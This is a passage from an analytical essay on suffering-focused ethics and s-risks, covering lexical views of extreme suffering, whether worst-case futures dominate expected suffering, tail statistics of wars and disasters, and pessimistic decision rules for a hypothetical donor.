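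The second step brings in happiness. By the fifth premise, there is some number of lousy lives that would make it bad to add them together with a billion blissful lives. A single tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so adding a billion blissful lives and one tortured life would also be bad. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives.

Mogensen measures whole lives, so Ben's hour of agony would not make his life a tortured one. Other lexical views apply to episodes of suffering, so they would count that hour.

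Some philosophers think thought experiments support the conclusion directly. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery, and a few citizens walk away. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with them because using the child in this way is wrong, rather than because no amount of happiness could make up for her suffering. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and her misery does nothing to produce the city's happiness, although saving her would destroy it. Jamie Mayerfeld, who discusses a similar case from William James, says his own reaction doesn't change. The case therefore gives the conclusion little support among people who don't already find it attractive.

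### Ways out of the argument

Mogensen is most troubled that the conclusion seems to make human extinction desirable. If humanity survives, it is almost certain that someone will have a tortured life, and on this view no amount of future happiness can make up for it. He replies that a defender could set the threshold at such an appalling level of suffering that it is unclear whether anyone will ever reach it. He adds that the view only ranks populations, so there might still be other reasons to preserve humanity. But he expects many people to want a way to reject the argument itself.

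Giving up completeness helps little, because the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of happy ones. That number might be ten billion, a figure the philosopher Tim Mulgan used in a related example. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in a billion billion.

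One could also reject the premise that compares tortured lives with lousy ones. Anyone who does so would most naturally accept that ten billion lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lives that are barely not worth living. Many people find this claim, called the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, very hard to believe. One can avoid it by saying that neither population is better and that they aren't equally good. This gives up completeness, but the remaining premises still imply that wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than letting it continue, if the future contains enough tortured lives.

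Mogensen finds it more interesting to reject the last premise. Perhaps some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of lousy lives. This follows from a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The theory compares outcomes by their total deep scores and uses the trivial scores only to break ties. A lousy life has a deep score of zero, so no number of them can cancel out a deeply good life. Rhys Southan points out in the *Summary* of the paper that a tortured life could still be worse than any number of lousy ones on this theory, while enough happy lives might outweigh the tortured one.

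This is probably the best of the escapes, but it is also a lexical view, since it gives deep goods absolute priority over trivial bads. It therefore has the same difficulty with risk as the view it replaces. Mogensen sets that difficulty aside, noting that the philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that lexical views lead to absurdity when extended to risky choices.

### Lexical views combined with expected value

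A lexical view ranks outcomes, but a person who doesn't know which outcome will follow also needs a rule for choosing between options. The simplest rule applies expected value to extreme and lesser suffering separately. She picks the option with the least expected extreme suffering, and compares expected lesser suffering only if options tie.

Any difference in the probability of extreme suffering then outweighs any amount of lesser suffering. Some people accept extreme versions of this view. In a poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists, the most popular answer was that even an almost infinite number of days of extreme happiness could not outweigh one day of drowning in lava. Some commenters said the same of a one-in-a-googol chance (1 in 10^100) of a single minute in lava. The combined rule implies this if extreme suffering also has lexical priority over happiness.

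A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks a similar question about pain alone. Would you prefer ten years of annoying pain to a one-in-a-googol chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain? Under the combined rule, you should take the ten years. Without a lexical view, expected value gives the same answer only if a second of excruciating pain is more than 10¹⁰⁹ times as bad as a second of annoying pain.

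The combined rule resembles maximin in these cases, but it still depends on probability. Suppose one option leads to 100,000 units of extreme suffering for certain, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to 1,000,000 units and otherwise leads to none. A follower of maximin chooses the certain 100,000. Under the combined rule, the gamble is far better because its expected suffering is only 1,000 units. A follower of the combined rule also chooses the programme that stops a dictator but adds 1 unit of suffering to every future, provided that the added suffering is mild, whereas a follower of classic maximin rejects it.

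In the donor's original table, the two rules agree if all the suffering in the worst future is extreme and all the suffering elsewhere is mild. Only the targeted programme then reduces extreme suffering, so she funds it at every p above zero. But extreme suffering already exists, and ordinary and bad futures would surely contain some. If the broad programme prevents just 1 unit of it in the bad future, which has a probability of 0.1, it prevents 0.1 units in expectation. The targeted programme prevents 100,000p, so she funds it only if p is above one in a million. A lexical view therefore doesn't automatically put s-risks first, because the donor still has to estimate how much extreme suffering each programme would prevent.

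The combination also weakens one of Mogensen's replies about extinction. If any chance of a tortured life outweighs all future happiness, then even if we are unsure whether such a life will ever occur, extinction would still look better unless it made tortured lives more likely.

Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, defends the combination in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (2022) against the charge that it would have people neglect everything except extreme suffering. Vinding replies that nobody can reliably tell from the outside who is suffering extremely. Severe depression may not look very bad, and a patient who wakes in agony under anaesthesia may look unconscious. So wherever suffering seems mild, there is some chance that it is extreme.

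In Vinding's example, one can help either a billion small beings or a million larger ones. The small kind is judged 10% likely to be capable of extreme suffering, and the larger kind 51%. The expected number of beings capable of extreme suffering is therefore 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so expected value favours helping the small beings by almost 200 to one. Someone who rounded the probabilities to 0 and 100% would help the larger ones instead. Vinding wouldn't rely on such calculations alone, since the estimates may be badly wrong.

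This reply answers the charge of neglect well, but it does not make mild suffering matter more in its own right. A headache still counts mainly because it may be a sign of something worse, or because ignoring it might make people callous about worse things. The reply therefore gives someone who finds the lava answer absurd no reason to change her mind.

### Lexicality in expectation

Vinding also describes ways to prioritise extreme suffering in practice without accepting a lexical view in theory. One is to hold that the badness of suffering rises much faster than its intensity. A single instance of the worst suffering might then be worse than all the mild suffering that could physically exist in the part of the universe people can affect, though not worse than every imaginable amount.

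The practical version avoids a common argument against lexical views, which proceeds by small steps. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit is terrible, but doing it to a hundred people at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and to ten thousand people at 199.98 worse still. If the steps continue, a vast number of people in uncomfortable water ends up worse than one person boiled. Someone with a lexical view has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity. The practical version is compatible with every step, because by 110 degrees the argument needs 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people, far more than could ever exist.

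In the weaker version, which Vinding calls "lexicality in expectation", mild suffering could outweigh a single case of extreme suffering, but the expected amount of extreme suffering is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. Suppose a minute of extreme suffering is as bad as a million minutes of headache, and that the future could contain at most 10²⁴ minutes of headache. If the expected amount of extreme suffering is 10²⁰ minutes, it is a hundred times as bad as all those headaches. If it is 10¹⁷ minutes, the headaches could be worse, and extreme suffering would lose its priority.

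With this exchange rate, a one-in-a-googol chance of a minute in lava would be as bad as a minuscule fraction of a second of headache, so almost any benefit would outweigh it. The weaker version therefore avoids the strangest result of the combined rule, but it also gives less reason to prioritise extreme suffering. Even if extreme suffering makes up nearly all the badness of the future, a donor who can prevent either one minute of it or two million minutes of headache should prevent the headaches. The large amount of extreme suffering is a reason for her to look for ways to reduce it, but she still has to compare what each option would achieve.

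### Mendola's Hedonic Maximin Principle

The philosopher Joseph Mendola combines all three priorities. In *Goodness and Justice* (2006), he defends the Hedonic Maximin Principle, on which pleasure is the basic good, pain is the basic evil and the worst-off come first. In the chapter *Maximin, Risks, and Flecks*, he identifies three features of the principle as controversial. It favours the worst-off however much those who remain better off lose. It applies to "flecks of experience", which are parts of single moments, rather than to whole lives. It also applies maximin to risks, which makes it very averse to risk.

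Because the flecks are so small, giving priority to the worst-off means giving priority to the worst pain. Ann has the worse life, but Ben's hour of agony contains the worst flecks, so Mendola's principle favours Ben.

Mendola's direct argument, in the chapter *Just Construction*, starts from the claim that the value of pleasure and pain is ordinal, meaning that one can rank experiences from worst to best but not say how much worse one is than another. This could lead to maximin, because a ranking is enough to find the worst experience but not to add up suffering. But the claim is hard to accept in full. Going from a mild headache to torture seems a much bigger change than going to a slightly stronger headache, and if such comparisons make sense, pain has at least rough amounts.

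He also argues that the principle fits common sense, at least compared with equally general and abstract intuitions, though he admits he didn't expect this. Part of its appeal is that it answers the familiar complaint that utilitarianism maximises total well-being without regard to who gets it. This supports giving priority to people who are badly off, but it is much weaker support for giving priority to flecks, since the complaint is usually about unfairness between people and doesn't concern how to treat risk.

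Reviewers have mostly criticised other parts of the theory. In her review of *Goodness and Justice*, Elinor Mason objects to Mendola's account of group action, which says that you should leave a beneficial group effort only if you could do more good alone than the whole group does. She points out that if the group would succeed without you, leaving to do some extra good has the better result. She also objects to his argument for hedonism, which claims that painfulness is a kind of felt disvalue. She thinks this claim is trivial if it means only that pain is painful, and assumes what he needs to prove if it means that pain is objectively bad. This second objection does affect the maximin principle, because Mendola's direct argument for that principle relies on the value he finds in pleasure and pain.

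Mendola later gave up hedonism. Bekka Williams's review of his 2014 book *Human Interests* explains that he came to base well-being on desires, but still compared people at single moments and put the worst-off first. Williams criticises his views on group action and responsibility, but says that her objections do not affect this principle.

His treatment of risk is easier to challenge. Even if pains can only be ranked, that doesn't mean we should ignore how likely the worst one is. Someone who can't say how much worse agony is than a headache can still prefer a one-in-a-million chance of agony to a one-in-ten chance. A follower of leximin has this preference once she knows the probabilities.

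## When the worst futures account for most expected suffering

Someone who goes by expected value has to ask whether the worst futures account for most expected suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann calls this claim the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis". He thinks that if it is true, it is worth studying particular terrible scenarios and how to prevent them, and that otherwise people should prefer strategies that do some good in many or all futures.

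### Tail shares and the Gini coefficient

If we rank every possible future from most suffering to least, the worst 1% are the futures at the top of the ranking whose probabilities add up to 1%. Their tail share is the fraction of all expected suffering that they contain. Baumann suggests the hypothesis might mean that this share is above 50%, or that the share of the worst 5% is above 80%, though he admits that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

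In the donor's table, the worst 1% of futures consist of the worst future and enough of the bad ones to make up the rest. They account for about 85% of expected suffering if p is one in a thousand, but only about 6% if p is one in a million.

His other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and it approaches 1 if nearly all the suffering falls in a sliver of futures. If s(q) is the tail share of the worst fraction q, then

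G = 2 ∫₀¹ s(q) dq − 1

Baumann would count the hypothesis as true if G is about 0.75 or higher. For comparison, he puts the Gini coefficient of global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

He then assesses some common distributions. The normal distribution clearly fails. He finds the most plausible support for the hypothesis in a lognormal distribution with a high variance and a Pareto distribution with an index close to 1.

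A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of that logarithm. A future at the edge of the worst 1% contains about 10 times as much suffering as the median future if σ is 1, about 100 times as much if σ is 2, and about 1,000 times as much if σ is 3. The worst 1% of futures account for a share of expected suffering equal to Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is 2, this share is Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

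In a Pareto distribution with index a, doubling an amount of suffering divides the chance of exceeding it by 2ᵃ, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The amount that only a fraction q of futures exceed is proportional to q^(−1/a). If a is above 1, the average among those futures is always the same multiple of that amount, a/(a − 1). Multiplying the average by q and dividing by the overall mean gives the tail share:

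s(q) = q^(1 − 1/a)

With an index of 2, the worst 1% of futures therefore account for 0.01^(1/2), or 10%, of expected suffering. Their share rises to 0.01^(1/3), or 22%, with an index of 1.5, and to 0.01^(1/11), or 66%, with an index of 1.1.

| Distribution | Share of worst 1% | Share of worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
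| Lognormal, sigma 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, sigma 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 10% | 22% | 0.33 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 0.83 |

The measures can give different results. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of 2 easily passes the Gini test but fails both tests based on tail shares. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1 has almost the same Gini coefficient, but its worst 1% of futures account for nearly twice as large a share of the suffering.

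The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the hypothesis because it also reflects differences among the milder futures. If 80% of futures contained no suffering and the other 20% contained equal amounts, the coefficient would be 0.8, although the worst 1% would account for only 5% of the suffering. The share of suffering in the worst futures is closer to what people mean when they say the worst cases dominate.

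### Outcomes and world states

What counts as a future also matters. People don't know how large the universe is or whether they live in a simulation, and the answers could enormously change the total amount of suffering. Baumann points out that this uncertainty alone could make the distribution of outcomes very unequal, but he doubts that this kind of inequality matters for deciding what to do.

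He prefers to compare world states. A world state describes civilisation at a chosen time, including which values have power behind them, how well the main actors cooperate and what technology they have. He assigns each state the amount of suffering expected to follow from it, given the remaining uncertainty. He chooses the time when civilisation reaches a steady state, but says one could also choose the arrival of transformative AI, or a date 100 or 200 years from now.

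For example, suppose civilisation is equally likely to end up cooperative or hostile, and a hostile one causes twice as much suffering. There is also a 1% chance that the universe is so large that it contains a million times as much suffering either way. The worst 1% of outcomes, which are those in which the universe is huge, then account for 99.99% of expected suffering. If we compare world states instead, the hostile half accounts for two-thirds of expected suffering and the worst 1% for only 1.3%. The donor's best plan is to make civilisation more cooperative whatever the size of the universe, which affects only how much good the plan does.

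Averaging in this way can lower the tail share but never raise it. How far the share falls depends on how much detail a world state includes. If the description included the size of the universe, the share would return to 99.99%. Two people could therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about whether the worst futures account for most expected suffering.

### Wars, disasters and crime

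To get a starting estimate, Baumann asks whether the worst cases account for most of the harm from other bad things. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that war casualties have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large values are much more common than under a bell curve. Natural disasters are also commonly modelled this way, and he thinks it is right to focus on severe ones, though people don't seem to worry about an earthquake that could kill half the population. Homicide is far worse than theft, but he finds it unclear whether the worst crimes do the most harm overall. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes.

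He concludes that common sense gives moderate support to focusing on the worst cases. But police budgets and public worries only show how people respond to harm, and those responses may be poor. Data on deaths are better evidence, and war deaths appear to have a heavier tail than his conclusion implies.

This is easy to miss because researchers describe the tail in different ways. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found an exponent of 1.53. This exponent describes how quickly the probability density falls and is one higher than the Pareto index, so the index is 0.53.

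Two papers that Baumann cites give similar results. In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) found exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for conflicts and 1.48 to 1.81 for disasters, so the indices are again below 1. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and reported a shape parameter of 1.5 to 1.6. This parameter is the reciprocal of the index, so the index is about 0.65.

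Anyone who mistook Clauset's 1.53 for the index would think that the worst 1% of wars hold about 20% of expected deaths. The true index is so low that an unlimited Pareto distribution would have no finite mean, but Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war cannot kill more people than there are. The tail share then depends on where the tail stops. On Clauset's curve, the worst 1% of wars above his threshold account for these shares of expected deaths:

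- 37% if no war can kill more than 20 million people, slightly above the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War
- 57% if the limit is 100 million
- 92% if the limit is 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015

So the case for tail dominance in war rests largely on wars worse than any in the record. Even in the record, though, the Second World War alone accounts for about two-fifths of the 40.2 million deaths that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count across 662 wars of all kinds in the Correlates of War database.

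In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that the largest wars become so large by escalating, and are neither unusually long nor unusually intense at the start. In each further year of fighting, there is about a 10% chance that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% chance that they will grow at least tenfold.

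Very large civil wars tend to calm down, perhaps because rebels run out of people and money, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. Simulations based on these patterns closely reproduced the sizes of both kinds of war, although the researchers had data on few interstate wars and relied partly on data from civil wars.

Understanding how harm grows may be more useful for thinking about s-risks than any particular tail exponent. Harm that grows by multiplication has a heavy tail unless something slows its growth as it gets larger. People can investigate whether anything would slow down a catastrophe caused by a dictator or by competing AI systems, even without a record of past cases.

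For war as well, whether extremes seem to dominate the death toll can depend on whether one counts wars or attacks. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but about 2.5 for single events within a war, such as attacks. The index for events is then about 1.5, so the worst 1% of events account for only about 22% of the deaths.

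Researchers still disagree about whether large wars have become rarer since 1945. Clauset counts five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before. But when he simulates a constant risk of large wars, a period at least this peaceful occurs 62% of the time. He estimates that the trend would have to last another 100 years to be statistically convincing.

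Two recent papers use methods that make more assumptions than Clauset's. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds some support for a decline in the deadliness of large wars, but its method starts from the expectation that any changes came in 1914 and 1939. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) estimates when a change happened by combining battle deaths with how often the term "anti-war" appears in print, assuming that both reflect the same underlying shift. Because of these assumptions, the papers are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that anything changed. A decline in large wars also would not by itself mean that the remaining risk has a light tail.

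The financial costs of disasters are distributed much like the deaths. *The Long Tail of Disaster* ranks the costliest disasters and finds that the cost roughly halves each time the rank doubles. If this held exactly for all 125 disasters on the list, the costliest would account for 18% of the total cost and the top six for 45%.

The evidence from wars and disasters thus supports tail dominance more than Baumann allows. But it measures deaths or money, not suffering, and it covers many events in a single history, while tail dominance is a hypothesis about alternative futures, only one of which will happen.

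### How wide the range of futures is

Baumann considers several reasons why the worst cases might dominate future suffering even more than they dominate war. One is that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so a few could be vastly worse. He replies that wars also vary enormously in size.

Researchers have also described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as an agent carrying out a threat to cause it. But he thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise, and one can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. He is unsure whether people's great uncertainty about the future supports prioritising the worst futures. It leaves room for wagers on unlikely disasters, but it may also reduce the differences in expected suffering between world states.

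He also looks at the suffering that humans cause today. He thinks it is unclear whether factory farming accounts for most of it once one includes industrial fishing, insect farming and animals that people harm by accident. He adds that this is a slightly different matter, because it concerns sources of suffering within one world rather than different possible worlds.

None of this changes his original view much. He recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. This recommendation applies to world states, since he agrees that the worst outcomes are more likely to dominate if one counts futures as they turn out.

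He suggests modelling future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values, which makes it roughly lognormal. The share of expected suffering in the worst futures then depends on sigma. He gives no figure for sigma, but he says it is unclear whether expected suffering varies between world states by more than about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. That is a very wide range, though he treats it as a reason for moderation. If it covers the middle 99% of world states, sigma is about 2.7 and the worst 1% account for 64% of expected suffering. Their share falls to 41%, with a sigma of about 2.1, if the range covers the middle 99.9%. His rough guess therefore puts the share close to the 50% bar, either above or below it.

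Four independent lognormal factors, each with a sigma of 1, give a product with a sigma of 2, and nine give a sigma of 3. Fewer are needed if the factors are positively correlated, which seems likely for some of them, because a civilisation with cruel values will probably also be worse at resolving conflicts peacefully. A sigma of 2 or more is therefore quite plausible, though nobody has measured it.

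### Why a large tail share does not settle priorities

Even if the worst futures account for most expected suffering, the donor might do more good elsewhere. In her table, the worst future accounts for more than half of expected suffering once p is above about 0.00019. But the targeted programme prevents 100,000p units in expectation and the broad one prevents 38 − 20p, so the targeted one prevents more only if p is above about 0.00038. If p is 0.0003, for example, the worst future accounts for 61% of expected suffering, but the broad programme prevents 38 units and the targeted one only 30.

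This happens because the broad programme removes a fifth of the suffering in the other futures, while the targeted one removes only a tenth of the suffering in the worst. More generally, suppose targeted work removes a fraction t of the suffering in the worst futures, and equally expensive broad work removes a fraction b of the suffering in all the others. Targeted work is then better if the tail share is above

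b / (b + t)

In the table this is 0.2/0.3, so the worst future has to account for two-thirds of expected suffering before the donor should target it. If the broad programme removed only 1% of the suffering in the other futures, a share of just over 9% would be enough. Whether the worst futures account for more than half of expected suffering therefore has no special importance for her choice.

The required tail share rises if broad work also helps in the worst future. If the broad programme removed a twentieth of the suffering there, the targeted programme would be better only if the tail share were above 80%, which requires p to be above about 0.00076.

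Baumann anticipates this gap. He says that, in theory, one should work out how much suffering each intervention would prevent in every scenario and weight the results by probability. Since this is often impossible, he thinks a rule of thumb such as "focus on worst-case outcomes" can still be useful. But he warns that there may be little anyone can do about the worst scenarios, and that some may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent. The tractability of a scenario is as good a reason to focus on it as the amount of suffering it contains.

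### Many scenarios in the tail

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding accepts for the sake of argument that future suffering has a heavy tail. He argues that this would be a reason to pay less attention to the mildest scenarios, but not nearly enough reason to focus on a few of the worst.

One of his examples is income in the United States in 2019. By his figures, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of all income, the top 7% about 25% and the top 20% roughly half. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the figures almost match an exponential distribution (6%, 26% and 52%), which does not have a heavy tail. His figures for American wealth in 2007 are a better test. The richest 1% owned 35% and the next 4% owned 27%, while the bottom 60% had less than 5%. This closely matches a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 2.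 If future suffering were distributed this way, anyone who worked only on the worst 1% would ignore almost two-thirds of it.

Vinding's main objection is that a small percentage of scenarios can still include many different ones. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, are over three million people who made their money in many industries. His most extreme example is the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts in which 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. That distribution would easily pass Baumann's 50% test, but someone who had to prevent 135 different kinds of catastrophe would still have a broad task.

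This is a good objection to the claim that most expected suffering comes from a few scenarios, but a weaker objection to an individual specialising. The word "the" makes up about 7% of the corpus, thousands of times the average word's share. A researcher who found a single source responsible for 7% of all expected suffering would have an excellent reason to work on it, even if 134 other important sources remained. The objection matters more for a whole community, which might neglect most of the tail if everyone chose the same scenario.

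Vinding also argues that, even with a heavy tail, broad work may reduce more suffering in total despite being less effective in the very worst futures. He compares it with a strategy aimed entirely at the worst 3% of futures. If sigma is 2, those futures account for 55% of expected suffering, so a strategy that removes 1% of the suffering there reduces the total by 0.55%. A broad strategy that removes 0.6% of the suffering in every future does better. If sigma is 3, the worst 3% account for 87%, and the targeted strategy does better, reducing the total by 0.87%. He does not claim that broad strategies are in fact as effective as the one in this example.

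His best candidate is movement building, which means getting more people to care about reducing suffering and work on it. These people could address many risks, take the easiest opportunities on each, and find out which risks are worst. The last benefit seems especially valuable if the worst scenarios include some that nobody has thought of. Baumann adds in a footnote, crediting Vinding for the point, that one can accept the hypothesis and still prefer robust strategies because so much remains unknown.

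Vinding also thinks uncertainty favours a broad approach. He compares a narrow focus to drawing one of a hundred tickets in the hope of getting the longest, even though one's best guess may well be wrong. This comparison doesn't quite support his conclusion. If each ticket's benefit is proportional to the money spent on it, splitting the money equally among all hundred gives the same expected result as putting it all on one at random. Even a weak clue about which ticket is longest makes concentrating the money better in expectation. Uncertainty favours spreading the money only if the first dollars spent on each risk do more good than later ones, or if spreading it helps people learn. Vinding gives both of these stronger reasons elsewhere in the essay.

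He adds that people tend to focus on the hypothesis they find most plausible and to be overconfident about their priorities. That is a fair warning to specialists, but people can be just as overconfident about what a movement will achieve.

### Tails in both directions

The tail described so far contains only futures in which things go terribly wrong. In another essay, *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021), Vinding argues that human civilisation could also prevent suffering on an enormous scale, for example by settling regions of space where an alien civilisation would otherwise cause it. If N civilisations together cause an amount S of suffering and nothing is known to set humanity apart, one should expect humanity to cause S/N. But we can infer little from this average about how far above or below it humanity might fall.

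Preventing human extinction would help in futures where humans stop others from causing suffering, but would do harm in futures where humans cause it themselves. Improving people's values and their ability to cooperate seems good in both cases. Vinding also cites Lukas Finnveden's estimate that, in expectation, other civilisations will already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth gets there, and would eventually reach about 70% of the rest. Only about 1.5% would then stay empty without humans, so how well humans treat others would matter much more than whether they expand.

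The estimate relies on the self-indication assumption, the controversial principle that one's own existence is evidence that many observers exist. Vinding calls the estimate's assumptions speculative and accepts that the beneficial tail is much smaller if humanity will be alone.

Tail shares are also harder to interpret when humanity might prevent suffering as well as cause it. If humanity is expected to cause 1,000 units of suffering and prevent 900, the net total is 100 units, and the harmful futures account for 1,000% of it. Working out what a project does in each tail is better than asking which tail contributes more.

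Vinding's essay is about the effect of civilisation as a whole, but individual projects may also have extreme effects in both directions. Effective altruists often say that the best ways of doing good are orders of magnitude better than the average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for believing this also suggest that some projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ineffective or moderately harmful ones. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they conclude that one should judge a type of intervention by its worst examples as well as its best. They add that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the most valuable things one can do.

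Work on the worst futures seems particularly exposed to this danger, because anything that can make them much less likely can probably also make them more likely. For example, a new dictator could take over the tools that stopped the old one. If the targeted programme has a one-in-four chance of making the worst future a tenth worse instead of a tenth better, its expected benefit falls by half. The donor should then choose it only if p is above about 0.00076, twice the original threshold.

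### The case for specialised work

Anthony DiGiovanni gives the best reply to these objections in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to reducing s-risks. He thinks targeted work is generally less likely to backfire than broad work, because it changes only a few factors that people can understand relatively well. A project to make political institutions more stable affects almost everything that happens afterwards, so nobody can check all the consequences. By contrast, a researcher might study why advanced AI systems with different goals could fail to compromise and end up in a destructive conflict. She can work out which design changes would make such a conflict less likely, and look for ways those changes could make things worse.

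DiGiovanni also suggests that ordinary futures may need less help, because if no s-risk occurs, future people may have the technology and the will to eliminate familiar causes of severe suffering such as disease and poverty. Broad work that speeds this up would then achieve less than it seems to. Suppose that, in the donor's table, people in the ordinary and bad futures would make half of the broad programme's improvements without it. The programme then prevents only about 19 units in expectation, and the targeted programme is better if p is above 0.00019.

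Preventing the worst may also be easier than making the future excellent. A flourishing future needs many things to go right, whereas a massive increase in suffering may depend on a relatively simple condition that people can block. DiGiovanni gives the example of AI, where avoiding s-risks may require solving only part of the problem of controlling its behaviour, though he acknowledges that this is uncertain.

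Donors have a further reason to specialise if projects differ greatly in how much good they do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Fat tails discourage compromise* considers someone who cares equally about two goals. Many projects will do fairly well on both if the benefits of projects follow a bell curve, but if the benefits are lognormal, the best projects for one goal are so much better than the rest that it probably makes sense to choose one of those, even if it does little for the other. A donor who wants to help in both the worst futures and ordinary ones might therefore do better to fund an outstanding specialist project than one that is decent at both. This argument depends on how much projects differ, so it could hold even if the futures themselves did not have a heavy tail.

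Neglectedness may be the strongest consideration. DiGiovanni notes that much less effort goes into reducing s-risks than into other work on the long-term future, so the best opportunities are more likely to still be available. Suppose the worst futures hold only 30% of expected suffering, but work on the rest has a hundred times as much funding. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, and the two problems are otherwise equally easy to reduce, a dollar spent on the worst futures does about 43 times as much good as a dollar spent on the rest, even though the worst futures don't account for most expected suffering.

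That advantage shrinks if people with other goals are already doing work that reduces s-risks. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation, which many people try to reduce because they want better government. Their work may also make s-risks less likely. The donor would have to count the money spent on such work as well, and look for projects that nobody else has a reason to fund.

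## Rules that use probabilities but favour avoiding the worst

A donor who fears the worst futures can use probabilities and still be more cautious than if she took a plain average. If she can give only a range for p, the probability of the worst future, she can judge each programme by the most pessimistic figure in that range. If she knows p, she can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

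### A range of probabilities

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule for people who have a range of probabilities rather than a single estimate. Under this rule, the donor works out each option's expected value under every probability distribution she regards as admissible and judges the option by the lowest. Since she is counting suffering, the lowest value means the highest expected suffering.

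Suppose she trusts the figure of 0.1 for the bad future but can say only that p lies between zero and some upper bound. Expected suffering rises with p whichever option she picks, so the upper bound is the most pessimistic value of p.

| Option | Expected suffering | If p is at most 0.0001 | If p is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 190 + 999,900p | 290 | 1,190 |
| Broad programme | 152 + 999,920p | 252 | 1,152 |
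| Targeted programme | 190 + 899,900p | 280 | 1,090 |

She funds the targeted programme if the range goes up to 0.001, and the broad one if it goes up to 0.0001. She switches at an upper bound of about 0.00038, the same threshold as when she knows p.

The lower end of her range doesn't affect her choice. She acts as if she knew that p was 0.001, whether the range runs from 0 to 0.001 or from 0.0009 to 0.001. She therefore has to defend her upper bound, which is hard when there is no record to estimate it from. Someone who shares Baumann's view that the probability of an s-risk is at least 0.001 must have an upper bound at least that high, but she doesn't need a pessimistic rule, because the targeted programme leaves less expected suffering at every p in her range.

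Maxmin expected utility becomes ordinary expected value if the donor admits only one distribution. If she admits every distribution, it becomes maximin, because one of them makes the worst future certain and the lowest expected value of each option is then its worst outcome. Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much each programme achieves. If the targeted programme removed only 100 units from the worst future, a follower of maximin would still fund it, but under maxmin expected utility the donor would fund it only if her upper bound was above about 0.32.

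The rule can also favour making the worst future less likely, depending on how she describes her ignorance. The prevention programme stops a dictator but does nothing about suffering simulations, and it adds 1 unit to every future. If she thinks each of the two dangers has a probability of up to 0.001, doing nothing could leave 2,190 units in expectation, while prevention leaves at most 1,191, so she chooses prevention. If she can say only that the two dangers together have a probability of up to 0.001, all of that probability may belong to the simulations. Prevention could then leave 1,191 units in expectation and doing nothing at most 1,190, so she rejects the programme to avoid a single unit, as a follower of maximin would.

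α-maximin, a less pessimistic variant, lets her average each option's highest and lowest expected values, using weights she chooses. With a range from 0 to 0.001, putting half the weight on the pessimistic end, 0.001, means acting as if p were 0.0005. She funds the targeted programme if she gives that end at least 38% of the weight. This avoids treating the top of the range as the truth, but she now has to justify the weight as well as the range.

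### Cluelessness about the long term

Philosophers call people clueless about an action if its distant consequences could easily outweigh its immediate ones and nobody can tell whether the distant ones are good or bad on balance. Imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probability distributions, seem a more honest way to represent this than a single figure such as 0.001. That supports the first half of Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach, which is to use a set of distributions.

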